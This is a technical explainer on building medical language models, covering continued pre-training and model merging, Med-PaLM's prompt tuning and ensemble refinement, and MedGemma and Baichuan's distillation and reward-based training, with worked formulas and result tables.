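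They merged by spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP. Take one block of weights from the original model and write it as a long list of numbers, **w₀**. The same block after medical training is **w₁**. Each list is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow with a length and a direction. The angle Ω between the two arrows comes from

cos Ω = (**w₀** · **w₁**) / (|**w₀**| |**w₁**|),

and the merged weights are

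slerp(**w₀**, **w₁**; *t*) = [sin((1 − *t*)Ω) / sin Ω] **w₀** + [sin(*t*Ω) / sin Ω] **w₁**.

Setting *t* = 0 gives the original model and *t* = 1 gives the medical one. Values in between turn the arrow from one direction towards the other, moving its tip along an arc. An ordinary average moves the tip along a straight line instead, which makes the arrow shorter in the middle.

Suppose a block has only two weights, with **w₀** = (1, 0) and **w₁** = (0, 1), so the angle between the vectors is 90°. At *t* = 0.5, both SLERP coefficients are sin 45° / sin 90° ≈ 0.707, so the merged vector is (0.707, 0.707) and still has length 1. The ordinary average is (0.5, 0.5), with length 0.707. At *t* = 0.25, SLERP gives (0.924, 0.383), which is closer to the original, **w₀**.

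A real model's weights before and after a short training run usually point in much more similar directions. At an angle of 10°, ordinary averaging would shorten the arrow by only 0.4%, so the value of *t* probably matters more than whether SLERP or ordinary averaging is used.

In both German studies, *t* varies with depth. The first layer takes its attention weights from the original model and its feed-forward weights from the medical one, the last layer does the reverse, and the layers in between mix weights from both models. The team borrowed this schedule from a 2025 materials science study and used it unchanged for every model, so it may not be the best for medicine or for large models.

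### Gains and side effects in DeFineMed

The table shows average accuracy on the four German tests, which are three medical subjects from MMLU and a translated MedQA. The standard errors are about 1.5 to 1.7 points.

| Starting model | Original | After medical training | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% |

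The two 7B models gained more than six points each, almost all of it before merging. The adapted Qwen model still scored well below the unadapted 24B model. To compare free-text answers, Doll and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a general model from OpenAI, choose the better of two. It chose the adapted Qwen 7B's answer over the original's in 66% of comparisons. Adaptation also raised the Qwen model's win rate against the unadapted 24B model from 9% to 31%.

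The 24B model improved on the exam questions, but the judge preferred the original model's answers. Its arithmetic score also fell from 65.0% to 53.8% in training and recovered only to 56.9% after merging. Merging is therefore not a dependable substitute for replay.

A second OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, checked 216 answers from each model for faults. It found fewer hallucinations, omissions and contradictions in the adapted 7B models' answers, but these answers were noticeably longer-winded, which the team attributes to the wordy training text. The adapted Mistral 7B also switched between languages unprompted in 207 of its 216 answers, compared with 12 before adaptation. The Qwen models did not have this problem.

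The automatic judge nevertheless rated the adapted Mistral 7B above the original. A German doctor might well disagree, and anyone who read a dozen of the adapted model's answers would have noticed the fault.

### Sounding medical before knowing more

In November 2026 the same team (Doll and colleagues) used the German corpus to examine what happens during training. They took eight instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, four from the Qwen2.5 family and four from Qwen3. They trained each model for one pass through the corpus, about 9.5 billion tokens, and saved 18 checkpoints. Before testing each checkpoint, they merged it with its original model.

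Each checkpoint answered German medical exam questions. It also wrote answers to 216 translated medical requests, and GPT-5-mini compared these with the original model's answers. A statistical model then turned the wins, losses and ties into a preference score.

To find out how quickly each measure improved, the team fitted a curve that rises steeply and levels off:

*y*(*x*) = *y*₀ + (*A* − *y*₀)(1 − e^(−*x*/*τ*)).

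Here *x* is the number of training tokens, *y*₀ the starting score, *A* the level the curve approaches, and *τ* a number that is larger when progress is slower. The model has made 90% of its total gain when e^(−*x*/*τ*) = 0.1, or at *x* = *τ* ln 10 ≈ 2.3*τ*. The team discarded curves that fitted the scores badly.

| Measure | Median tokens to reach 90% of the gain | Models with a usable curve |
|---|---|---|
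| Preference score | 1.7 billion | 8 of 8 |
| Change in word use | 1.9 billion | 5 of 8 |
| Exam accuracy | 3.5 billion | 6 of 8 |

Preference levelled off before exam accuracy in five of the six models with usable curves for both. This is suggestive but not conclusive. If the two measures improved at the same speed, a difference at least this consistent would appear about 6% of the time (*p* = 0.06). The 95% confidence interval for the typical delay runs from −0.3 to 3.9 billion tokens, which includes zero.

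Other results support this. When GPT-5-mini also rated the answers on separate qualities, ratings for helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped rising early, while those for factual accuracy kept rising, most visibly in the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models. The measure of word use compares how often each token appears in the adapted and original models' answers, so it needs no judge. It stabilized at about the same time as the preference score.

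A likely reason is that nearly every medical document in the corpus has the same formal tone and stock phrases, so almost every training step reinforces them. A single fact, such as a particular drug interaction, might appear in only a handful of the 7.3 million documents. After a short run, the model could write about that drug in the style of a package leaflet and still get the interaction wrong.

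The team also used HealthBench, which scores health conversations against criteria written by physicians. Only two of the eight models finished above their starting score. Qwen2.5 7B went from about 0.155 to 0.18 out of a maximum of 1, and Qwen3 0.6B rose from about 0.01 to between 0.02 and 0.05. These two models also had the clearest gains in exam accuracy, so HealthBench scores seem to depend more on knowledge than on style. The scores of the three larger Qwen3 models fell. The test used only 180 conversations, 151 of them machine-translated, and no medical expert reviewed the answers.

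Builders can detect the problem by saving checkpoints during training and testing each one on the same exam questions and open requests. If the preference score is rising while exam accuracy is flat, the model is probably picking up style. A large shift in vocabulary, measured by counting words, suggests the same thing if exam scores haven't improved. A clinician can also check the factual claims in a sample of answers against a reference, ignoring how well the answers read. Going by the medians in the table, builders who stop training when the preference score levels off would miss about a third of the available gain in exam accuracy, and they might also pay for a model that never gained much.

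### Three kinds of training on one corpus

Unlike these studies, *The Word and the Way*, from June 2026, compares continued training with training from scratch on the same text, using German encoders. The ChristBERT team trained three models on the same 13.5 gigabytes of text, about 40% of which is American hospital notes that a language model translated into German. One model continued from GeistBERT, a general German model. The other two started from random weights, one with GeistBERT's vocabulary and the other with a new medical vocabulary, as Gu and colleagues had recommended for English.

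| Task (F1 score) | Continued | From scratch, general vocabulary | From scratch, medical vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking diagnoses, treatments and drugs in discharge letters | 81.9 | 82.1 | 84.7 |
| Marking drug details in cardiology letters | 87.6 | 89.1 | 90.4 |
| Marking medical terms in cancer guidelines | 77.7 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Assigning disease codes to study summaries | 76.0 | 89.2 | 88.3 |
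| Assigning specialties to case reports | 94.2 | 94.6 | 92.2 |

The new vocabulary did best on both kinds of hospital letter, which are full of specialised terms. Continued training was slightly ahead on the guidelines and 13 points behind on disease codes. That gap may be due more to the checkpoint than to the method. GeistBERT itself scored only 80.7 on the disease-code task, while BioGottBERT, an older medical model also made by continued training, scored 88.1.

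The smaller differences deserve little weight. The test set for specialties contains only 81 labels, so changing two or three answers could reverse the order. The paper also has reporting errors. It lists identical figures for GeistBERT and the continued model on cardiology letters, and its text and table give different values for one discharge-letter score.

The continued model learned faster. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between (lower is better), started at 12.6 and levelled off within about 10,000 steps. The other two models started above 56,000 and took 40,000 to 50,000 steps to level off. The team trained all three for 100,000 steps, so it did not use this advantage to save computation.

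### When this route pays

The case for continued pre-training is strongest when a hospital works in a language that is rare in general models' training data and has to run the model itself. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering* that patient records in Sweden, for example, must be in Swedish, which makes up 0.15% of the documents in Llama 2's training data. Many hospitals also forbid sending clinical data to outside services. An open model with 27 billion weights or more needs at least 54 gigabytes of memory, while one with 1 to 2 billion fits on a laptop's graphics processor.

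Small models also lose the most points when the language of the questions changes. A model with 3 billion weights lost 12.4 points when Molavi and colleagues asked it the same medical questions in Swedish and had it answer directly. When the models reasoned before answering, none lost more than 2.7 points, so this approach is worth trying first.

How much a model gains from continued training depends on what it was already trained on. Touchent and de la Clergerie found that adding a period of next-word prediction to the usual recipe for continuing to train encoders improved scores by 2.8 points in French and 0.3 to 0.5 in English for models of the same size. They attribute the larger gain in French to the starting model, which had not been trained on dedicated biomedical sources. Likewise, the newer Qwen3 models generally gained less from German medical text than the Qwen2.5 models. A general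 model released in late 2026 may gain even less.

The benefit of continued training also depends on the model's size. In the November study, the gain in preference per unit of computation was more than ten times as large for the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model as for the 7B one. But the 7B model came closest to matching a larger model. Its preference score against the unadapted 14B model rose from 0.26 to 0.46, while the 3B model reached only 0.16 against the unadapted 7B. A hospital that can run a 7B model but not a 14B one therefore has a reasonable case for adapting the 7B.

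Continued pre-training on a small corpus can make a model worse. In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026) trained six models of 1 to 1.7 billion weights on about 400 million words of Italian medical text, including emergency department records, and then fine-tuned them on tasks such as filling in patient forms. Only one of the six scored higher than with fine-tuning alone, rising from 56.8 to 59.4. The score of the best model, Qwen3 1.7B, fell from 63.9 to 57.9 with the extra pre-training.

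The Italian corpus was less than a tenth the size of the German one, and the peak learning rate was ten times higher. Either difference could explain the poor results, as could the lack of general text in the mixture. Ferrazzi and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning is usually the better choice for small models. Fine-tuning took about two hours per model on one processor, while continued pre-training took 8 to 12 hours on three. However, while their best model beat the general Qwen3 32B by 9.2 points on the tasks it had trained for, it scored 39.3 on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 61.7 for Qwen3 32B.

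Another alternative is to train the model on worked answers from a larger one. Molavi and colleagues did this with a model of 1.2 billion weights and raised its score on Swedish medical questions from 23.5% to 52.0%, with no continued pre-training on medical documents. Builders who mainly want better exam answers should probably try this before collecting billions of words. Doll and colleagues doubt that continued pre-training alone is the most effective way to make a model's facts accurate enough for a clinic, so they recommend adding a system that looks up answers in trusted medical sources.

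## Instruction tuning: Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2

Google made Med-PaLM without further pre-training on medical text. The company's general model, Flan-PaLM, already had the highest MedQA score of any model in late 2022, but clinicians judged that only 61.9% of its answers to everyday health questions agreed with the scientific consensus. Singhal and colleagues tried to improve those answers without changing the model's weights. A few months later, for Med-PaLM 2, Google switched to a newer base model and retrained all of its weights.

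### From PaLM to Flan-PaLM

Med-PaLM starts from PaLM, which Google trained on web pages, books, Wikipedia, news articles, social media conversations and computer code. Google did not choose this text for its medical content, although it probably contained plenty. Google then instruction-tuned PaLM on a large collection of general tasks, some with step-by-step reasoning in the answers, to make Flan-PaLM.

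Singhal and colleagues tested both models at three sizes, with a few solved examples in each prompt (five, or three for PubMedQA).

| Test | Model | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | PaLM | 25.7% | 40.9% | 58.9% |
| MedQA | Flan-PaLM | 35.4% | 46.1% | 60.3% |
| MedMCQA | PaLM | 26.7% | 43.4% | 54.5% |
| MedMCQA | Flan-PaLM | 34.5% | 46.2% | 56.5% |
| PubMedQA | PaLM | 34.0% | 57.8% | 55.0% |
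| PubMedQA | Flan-PaLM | 67.6% | 77.2% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, the largest PaLM scored 33 points higher than the smallest, while instruction tuning added only 1.4 points to the largest. On PubMedQA, instruction tuning added 24 points. A likely reason for the difference is that PubMedQA supplies an abstract containing the evidence, so the model only has to read it and answer in the required form, whereas MedQA requires knowledge that is not in the question, most of which a model learns in pre-training.

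Flan-PaLM's record MedQA score of 67.6% also depended on how the team prompted it. They put worked examples of medical reasoning in the prompt, had the model write 11 reasoned answers to each question, and took the most common choice. This method, called self-consistency, raised the score from 60.3%. When the team replaced the medical examples with ones adapted from school arithmetic, the score fell only to 65.4%.

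### How instruction prompt tuning works

Fine-tuning a model with 540 billion weights takes a lot of computation, so the team adapted prompt tuning, a less demanding method that Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant introduced in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021). Prompt tuning uses embeddings that correspond to no word, like the virtual tokens in BioGPT, but it trains only these embeddings, which together form a "soft prompt".

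Google's version, instruction prompt tuning, has five steps:

1. Clinicians write good answers to a sample of health questions.
2. The developer freezes the model, so that training cannot change its weights.
3. A program creates 100 soft tokens, each a list of 18,432 random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5.
4. For each training example, the program places the soft tokens in front of the ordinary prompt, which contains written instructions, sample answers and the question.
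5. The model computes a probability for each token of the clinician's answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the soft tokens to make that answer more likely.

The quantity that training minimises in step 5 is

−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | **P**, *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where **P** is the soft prompt, *x* is the written prompt with the question, and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the clinician's answer. This is the same penalty as in pre-training, except that only **P** can change.

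Every later token can attend to the soft tokens as it does to words, so changing their numbers affects the whole answer, much as a written instruction at the top of the prompt would. However, people cannot read a soft prompt. Lester and colleagues found some recognisable words in their soft prompts when they had started from those words, but could not otherwise interpret the prompts.

Med-PaLM's soft prompt contains about 1.84 million numbers (100 × 18,432), or one for every 293,000 weights in the model. Training took 200 steps, with 32 examples in each. The team tried six combinations of training settings and had a clinician rank the answers to questions outside the training set to choose the best version. They did not rely on an automatic score because such scores may not match people's judgment of free-text answers.

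### Why 65 examples were enough

Five clinicians from the United States and Britain, with experience in primary care, surgery, internal medicine and paediatrics, wrote the example answers. The team drew the questions at random from three collections: common web searches (such as "Is blood in phlegm serious?"), questions that people had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and questions about medicines. The clinicians discarded examples they thought would be bad to imitate, which left 65. The 2022 preprint by Singhal and colleagues gives the number as 40. With 65 examples, training went through the whole set almost 100 times.

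So few examples could work because Flan-PaLM could already follow instructions and had learned many medical facts. The examples mainly had to show what a good reply includes. When asked how to tell whether ear pain is serious, Med-PaLM lists common causes and some rarer, more dangerous ones. It then recommends seeing a doctor if severe pain lasts more than a few days or comes with symptoms such as dizziness, fever or facial weakness. The same outline suits almost any symptom, and a few dozen answers are probably enough to convey it.

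Larger models also seem to need shorter soft prompts. Lester and colleagues got strong results on a set of general language tasks by giving a model with 11 billion weights a soft prompt of a single token. Most of their smaller models needed a longer prompt.

After tuning, clinicians judged that 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers agreed with the scientific consensus, but they found incorrect or inappropriate content in 18.7%, compared with 16.1% for Flan-PaLM. The exam results suggest that tuning added no medical knowledge. With self-consistency, Med-PaLM scored 67.1% on MedQA and Flan-PaLM 67.6%, a difference of about six questions.

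Other sources give slightly different scores for Med-PaLM. The preprint's 67.2% comes from a separate experiment in which the team trained a soft prompt on exam-style examples from clinicians. Even that did not improve on Flan-PaLM's 67.6%, which Google Research's *Med-PaLM* page lists as Med-PaLM's score.

### Med-PaLM 2 and its training mixture

Google built Med-PaLM 2 from PaLM 2. In *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025) attribute PaLM 2's advantage over PaLM to a better balance between model size and training data, a better mixture of text and an improved training objective. They used ordinary instruction tuning, which can change every weight. The preprint by Singhal and colleagues gives the number of examples and each collection's share of the training, from which the last column is calculated.

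| Collection | Type of question | Examples | Share of training | Appearances of each example per million drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US exam | 10,178 | 37.5% | 37 |
| MedMCQA | Indian exam | 182,822 | 37.5% | 2 |
| HealthSearchQA | Web searches | 45 | 17.6% | 3,900 |
| LiveQA | Questions to the National Library of Medicine | 10 | 3.9% | 3,900 |
| MedicationQA | Medicines | 9 | 3.5% | 3,900 |

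If the team had used every example equally often, the 64 long answers would have made up 0.03% of the training, and almost all the rest would have been multiple-choice practice. The team raised that share to 25%, so each long answer appeared about 1,900 times as often as each MedMCQA question. Such heavy repetition risks making the model memorise the wording of the examples. The team based each collection's share on its size, gave extra weight to collections with better and more varied examples, and checked the results on separate exam questions.

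Med-PaLM 2's well-known MedQA score of 86.5% comes from a version that the team tuned only on MedQA. The version trained on the full mixture scored 85.4%. The difference is smaller than the margin of error, about two points either way, but only the full-mixture version was trained to write answers for the public.

With the same five-example prompts, MedQA accuracy rose from 60.3% for Flan-PaLM to 79.7% for Med-PaLM 2. The base model and the medical training both changed, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. The base version of OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 86.1% with five examples in its prompt, so a high score did not require medical tuning.

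### Ensemble refinement

Google raised Med-PaLM 2's score from 79.7% to 85.4% with a new way of questioning it, called ensemble refinement. The procedure for each exam question is as follows:

1. Give the model the question and a prompt with worked reasoning, and sample 11 responses, each with an explanation and an answer. Some randomness in the choice of tokens makes the responses differ.
2. Add all 11 responses to the original prompt and question.
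3. Have the model write a new explanation and answer from this longer prompt. Do this 33 times.
4. Choose the most common of the 33 new answers.

In symbols, with *x* for the prompt and question, *e* for an explanation and *a* for an answer:

(*e*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) ~ *p*(· | *x*), for *i* = 1, …, 11

(*e*′ⱼ, *a*′ⱼ) ~ *p*(· | *x*, *e*₁, *a*₁, …, *e*₁₁, *a*₁₁), for *j* = 1, …, 33

final answer = the most frequent value among *a*′₁, …, *a*′₃₃.

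Suppose a patient has chest pain, and the model diagnoses pneumonia in six of its first 11 responses. In the other five, it diagnoses a blood clot in the lung, noting that the patient has a swollen leg and has just taken a long flight. Self-consistency would select pneumonia because it is the more common answer. In ensemble refinement, the model has the explanations in its prompt when it answers again, so it can choose the blood clot if the reasoning for it is better.

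The table shows the results alongside the number of times the model must run per question. The MMLU figures combine the six medical subjects.

| Test | Five solved examples | Self-consistency | Ensemble refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls per question | 1 | 11 | 44 |
| MedQA | 79.7% | 83.7% | 85.4% |
| MedMCQA | 71.3% | 71.5% | 72.3% |
| PubMedQA | 79.2% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| MMLU | 88.5% | 88.4% | 89.4% |

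Ensemble refinement takes 56,012 calls to answer MedQA's 1,273 questions once. Each question needs more than 44 times the compute of a single call, because 33 of its 44 calls also process the 11 earlier responses. Singhal and colleagues used the method only on multiple-choice tests because it takes so much compute, though it could also combine drafts of a longer answer.

Only the MedQA score improved much, and self-consistency accounted for 4.0 of the 5.7 points gained. Ensemble refinement added the other 1.7 points, or about 22 questions, but it used four times as many calls as self-consistency, so part of its lead may come from the extra samples. On PubMedQA, both methods did worse than a single call. Testing them on the intended task first would show a builder whether the extra calls are worth paying for. Google measured these gains on a 2023 model, and newer models that reason at length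 before answering may gain less.

### Choices for a builder

The two Med-PaLM models illustrate two ways of tuning.

| | Soft prompt (Med-PaLM) | All weights (Med-PaLM 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 65 | 193,064 |
| Numbers adjusted | 1.84 million | Every weight |
| Storage for each new task | About 4 megabytes | A full copy of the model |
| Extra input with each request | 100 tokens | None |

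A soft prompt suits a hospital that wants one large model to do several jobs, because it can keep a single copy and change the prompt for each job. Soft prompts work less well with small models. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, reports that prompt tuning becomes comparable with full fine-tuning at about 10 billion weights. The developer also needs access to the model's internals, since an ordinary chat service accepts only text.

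Keeping the weights fixed preserves what the model has already learned. Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts performed better than full fine-tuning when the test data came from a different field than the training data. Tuning every weight makes more sense for a small model, or for a developer with thousands of good examples of the task. Google never compared the two methods on the same base model, so Med-PaLM 2's higher scores are no evidence that full tuning is better.

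The right number of examples depends on their purpose. Sixty-five careful answers were enough to change how Med-PaLM replied to the public, but Google did not compare smaller and larger sets, so the best number could be well above or below 65. It would be sensible to start with 50 to 100, have clinicians review the results, and write more examples where the model still fails.

Having clinicians write training examples is expensive. *Refining medical large language models*, a review of thirteen medical models, describes two alternatives. Developers can have a language model generate the examples, or combine examples with retrieved documents. Generated examples are cheap enough to produce by the tens of thousands, but they can pass on the generating model's mistakes.

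The clinicians who wrote Med-PaLM's training examples generally dropped questions they could not answer ideally, for instance because the necessary information was unknown. This kept weak answers out of the training set, but it also removed questions that could have been used to show how to tell a patient that nobody knows the answer. I would expect a training set for a model in real use to include such questions, as well as some where the right reply is to ask for more information.

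Tuning on example answers can improve their length, completeness, tone and advice about when to seek help. It is a poor way to add medical facts, because a few dozen answers cover very few of them, and it cannot keep a model current after training ends. For difficult questions from doctors, Google therefore gave Med-PaLM 2 access to web search through a procedure called chain of retrieval:

1. The model drafts an answer.
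2. It splits the draft into separate claims and writes search queries to check them.
3. A program retrieves studies and web pages through Google search.
4. The model summarises each document.
5. It writes a final answer from the question and the summaries.

The team found it important to leave the draft out of the last step, so that the final answer would not stay too close to the first. They tried the procedure on 20 questions that specialists had sent to a consultation service at Stanford. Specialists preferred the model's answers to general physicians' answers 65% of the time, but they preferred other specialists' answers to the model's.

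### What became of the Med-PaLM line

Singhal and colleagues withheld Med-PaLM's weights because of the safety risks of unmonitored use in medical settings. Google instead gave selected customers access to Med-PaLM 2, and in December 2023 launched MedLM, a commercial service based on that model. Hospital Management reported that the service was open to Google Cloud users in the United States.

MedLM came in two sizes. According to Google Cloud's *MedLM model card*, the smaller one was newer, accepted longer inputs and could handle more requests. Google intended both for answering questions and drafting summaries that the user would check and approve. Tech Observer named two early users: HCA Healthcare, which used MedLM to help with medical notes in emergency departments, and Augmedix, a medical documentation company that had previously used Med-PaLM 2.

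Google's researchers moved on to Gemini models and in 2024 presented Med-Gemini, a family of medical models that scored 91.1% on MedQA with the help of web search. According to a reply in the Google Cloud forum thread *Using MedLM with google-genai lib*, Google had deprecated MedLM and would end access on 29 September 2025. Google Research's Med-PaLM page is out of date and still describes MedLM as available.

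As of December 2026, outside developers have no access to Med-PaLM, Med-PaLM 2 or MedLM. Google offers them the downloadable MedGemma models instead. Developers can still apply instruction prompt tuning and ensemble refinement to other models, since neither method depends on PaLM.

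## Distillation and reinforcement learning: MedGemma and Baichuan

Med-PaLM learned to answer the public's medical questions from 65 examples that clinicians wrote. Google's MedGemma and Baichuan's M2 and M3, which are among the leading downloadable medical models of 2025 and 2026, instead combine distillation and reinforcement learning. Both methods take far less of clinicians' time than writing examples, but errors in the teacher model's answers or in the rewards can cause errors in the finished model.

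### Copying a teacher's word probabilities

In ordinary instruction tuning, the training text contains one correct token at each step. Distillation can also use the probabilities that the teacher gave the alternatives. Suppose the teacher and the smaller model, called the student, have both processed a description of a patient with a cough and fever, and the next word is the most likely cause.

| Next word | Teacher's probability, *q* | Student's probability, *p* |
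|---|---|---|
| pneumonia | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| bronchitis | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| influenza | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The penalty is the cross-entropy between the two,

−Σᵥ *q*(*v*) log *p*(*v*),

where *v* runs over the possible words. Here it is −(0.7 log 0.4 + 0.2 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.3) ≈ 1.00. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.80, if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's. Training therefore makes "pneumonia" more likely and the other two less likely, "influenza" most of all. A single written answer would have shown only that "pneumonia" was right, and not that bronchitis was a better second guess than influenza. If the teacher is wrong, the same penalty trains the student to be wrong.

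MedGemma's tokenizer has 262,000 entries, so using the teacher's probabilities for all of them at every step would take a lot of computation. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Google samples 256 tokens at each step, favouring those to which the teacher assigns high probability, and trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for those tokens.

### Learning from a reward

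In reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question several times and a program gives each answer a reward. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a version of a common method called group relative policy optimization. It compares each of the *G* answers with the group's average:

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − (*R*₁ + … + *R*_G) / *G*.

If four answers receive rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the values of *A* are 0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. Training then makes the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the last two less likely, and limits the size of each update. If all four answers receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. The Baichuan team therefore removed questions that were too easy or too hard for the model.

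For an exam question, the reward can be 1 for the right option and 0 for a wrong one. Advice to a patient has no single right answer, so the developer needs another way to score it.

### How Google built MedGemma 1

The 4B version of MedGemma went through four stages. The details come from the *MedGemma Technical Report*.

| Stage | Part trained | Medical data |
|---|---|---|
| Image training | Image encoder (400 million weights) | 33 million images with text, weighted at 2% of the mixture |
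| Further pre-training | Language model | Medical images with text, weighted at 10% of the mixture |
| Distillation | Language model | About 199,000 existing questions and 200,000 synthetic ones |
| Reinforcement learning | Language model | Medical images with text, and most of the existing questions |

The image encoder converts a picture into lists of numbers that the language model can process like tokens. About 98% of the 33 million medical images were small patches of pathology slides, and the rest included X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans. Most of the data in the first two training stages was general data already used to train the original models.

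Google added no new text-only medical data in pre-training because it considered Gemma 3's original text data broad and large enough. It also chose the pre-training checkpoint based on results on medical images. The text-only 27B model skipped the first two stages, so it differs from the general Gemma 3 only through distillation and reinforcement learning.

The distillation questions were therefore the main source of new medical text training, and most of them resemble exam questions. Of the existing questions, 92% came from MedMCQA, 5% from MedQA, and about 4,000 (2%) from the public. To make each synthetic question, Google gave the teacher model five random existing questions and had it write a new one. The teacher also supplied the answers, so a gap in its medical knowledge could affect both the questions and the answers.

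This training method works well for exams. MedGemma 27B scored 87.7% on MedQA, compared with 74.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The method helped less with tasks missing from the training data. On EHRQA, Google's test of questions about patients' records, the 27B text model scored only two points above Gemma 3, and the 4B model scored three points below it.

Google then used reinforcement learning to train the 27B model on EHRQA's practice questions, which raised its test score from 86.3% to 93.6% and halved its errors. This is a useful precedent for hospitals because a program can check such answers automatically. However, the 10,437 practice questions covered just 42 simulated patients, and the test covered 19 more. None of the records contained clinical notes, which are often the only place where real records contain important facts.

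Google lists 1,000 PubMedQA examples in MedGemma's training data, as many as the entire expert-labelled set contains, including its 500 test questions. The team writes that it used only the training portions, so the figure may be a mistake, but MedGemma's PubMedQA scores deserve some caution.

### MedGemma 1.5 and a reward for matching words

Google released MedGemma 1.5 in January 2026, only in a 4B size. Google kept the image encoder unchanged, trained the language model further, and added specialist teacher models for CT scans, MRI scans and pathology slides.

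A CT scan is a stack of grey images, but the encoder accepts one colour picture at a time. Google's software feeds it at most 85 slices per scan, evenly spaced if the scan is longer, and each slice takes up 256 tokens. Each colour channel shows a different range of brightness: red for everything from air to bone, green for soft tissue, and blue for brain tissue and fresh bleeding. For pathology slides, the software picks up to 126 patches of tissue at random. A small tumour could fall outside the selected slices or patches, and the model could not find it however well it was trained.

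For pathology, the reinforcement learning reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference report's wording appears in the same order in the model's report. ROUGE-L can score a report highly even when it gives the opposite diagnosis. If the pathologist wrote "no evidence of carcinoma" and the model writes "evidence of carcinoma", all three of the model's words match, and they cover three of the pathologist's four. The F1 score, which combines these two shares, is 86 out of 100.

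Google also used ROUGE-L to test the result. MedGemma 1.5 scored 49.4, compared with 2.2 for MedGemma 1 and 12.2 for Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger general model. The test slides were new to the model, so it must have learned something that carries over, but part of the gain is probably just report style. In Google's earlier work on chest X-rays, the pre-trained MedGemma 4B scored 29.5 for its reports and the instruction-tuned version 21.9, which Google attributed to differences in reporting style. A pathologist would have to compare the diagnoses, ignoring the wording, to find out how much of the pathology gain is diagnostic.

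The new version was also worse at some tasks. Although its MedQA score rose from 64.4% to 69.1%, its PubMedQA score fell from 73.4% to 67.6%, and its score on SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images, fell from 72.3 to 59.8. A hospital with a working tool based on MedGemma 1 should repeat its own tests before switching.

### Baichuan-M2: practice with simulated patients

Baichuan's team started from the general model Qwen2.5-32B and, unlike Google, added plenty of medical text. Textbooks, treatment guidelines, drug databases and de-identified records made up 40% of the mixture in continued pre-training. The rest was general and mathematical text, on which the team penalised the model for moving away from the original Qwen's predictions. The team then instruction-tuned the model on 2 million examples, about a fifth of them medical. The general model DeepSeek-R1 wrote most of the step-by-step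 reasoning, so this stage was also a form of distillation.

Reinforcement learning then trained the model in three phases, first on questions with one right answer, next on open medical questions, and finally on conversations with simulated patients. The first phase improved diagnosis and treatment planning in complex cases more than it improved factual knowledge. The team expected this because the phase was meant to improve reasoning, not add facts.

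The simulated patient is a language model with a script that contains a medical history from a real, de-identified case, a personality and a social background. A patient who is short of money, for example, may resist an expensive treatment. A separate component checks each reply against the history, and another decides when to end the conversation. Early versions built on small models sometimes contradicted their histories, or made the exercise too easy by volunteering facts that the doctor was supposed to ask for.

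To score open answers, the team used rubrics, or lists of criteria with weights *w*ᵢ from −10 to 10. Negative weights are for things the answer should not contain. A language model acts as grader and decides whether each criterion applies (*a*ᵢ = 1) or not (*a*ᵢ = 0). *Baichuan-M3* gives the formula for the reward:

*R* = (Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *N*) / Σ |*w*ᵢ|,

where *N* is the sum of the negative weights. This keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

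For the woman on warfarin who asks how much ibuprofen she can take, a rubric might give 10 points for warning her about bleeding, 4 for suggesting that she ask about another painkiller, and −6 for stating a dose above the limit. Ignoring signs, the weights add up to 20, and *N* is −6. A reply with the warning and the suggestion scores (14 + 6)/20 = 1, while one that gives only the correct limit scores (0 + 6)/20 = 0.3.

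A blank reply would also score 0.3, which does no harm by itself because training compares answers to the same question. A missing criterion is a bigger risk. Without the criterion about bleeding, a reply could get full marks for suggesting another painkiller without mentioning the danger, and training would not correct the omission.

Baichuan's clinicians chose and weighted criteria from lists that a language model had drafted. The team then trained a second model to write rubrics for new conversations, and reports that these agreed with the experts' rubrics in 92.7% of comparisons across 100 cases. The test was lenient, though. Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged the agreement, and two criteria counted as matching if they assessed the same general quality.

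The grader also often misapplied negative criteria, judging whether an answer was good instead of whether it contained the fault described. Separate instructions for positive and negative criteria made the grading more reliable. Developers of such systems should test the grader on answers with known faults before training.

### Baichuan-M3: several teachers and a penalty for each step

For M3, Baichuan first used reinforcement learning to train separate experts in taking a patient's history, giving health advice, and general reasoning. It then distilled them into one student model. The student first learned to imitate saved answers from all the experts, with a penalty only on tokens to which it gave a lower probability than the expert did. Afterwards it generated its own answers, and training combined the task reward with a penalty for diverging from the experts. The method in this last stage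 favours one expert's approach over an average of them, which could be incoherent if, for example, one expert would ask about chest pain next and another would give advice.

The team also switched to training M3 with passive simulated patients, who mainly answered questions, because talkative ones had made the conversations hard to reproduce. In a quarter of cases, the conversation began partway through with a question from the patient, often an anxious one about how serious the illness was. These changes made training more stable, though real patients may be far less orderly.

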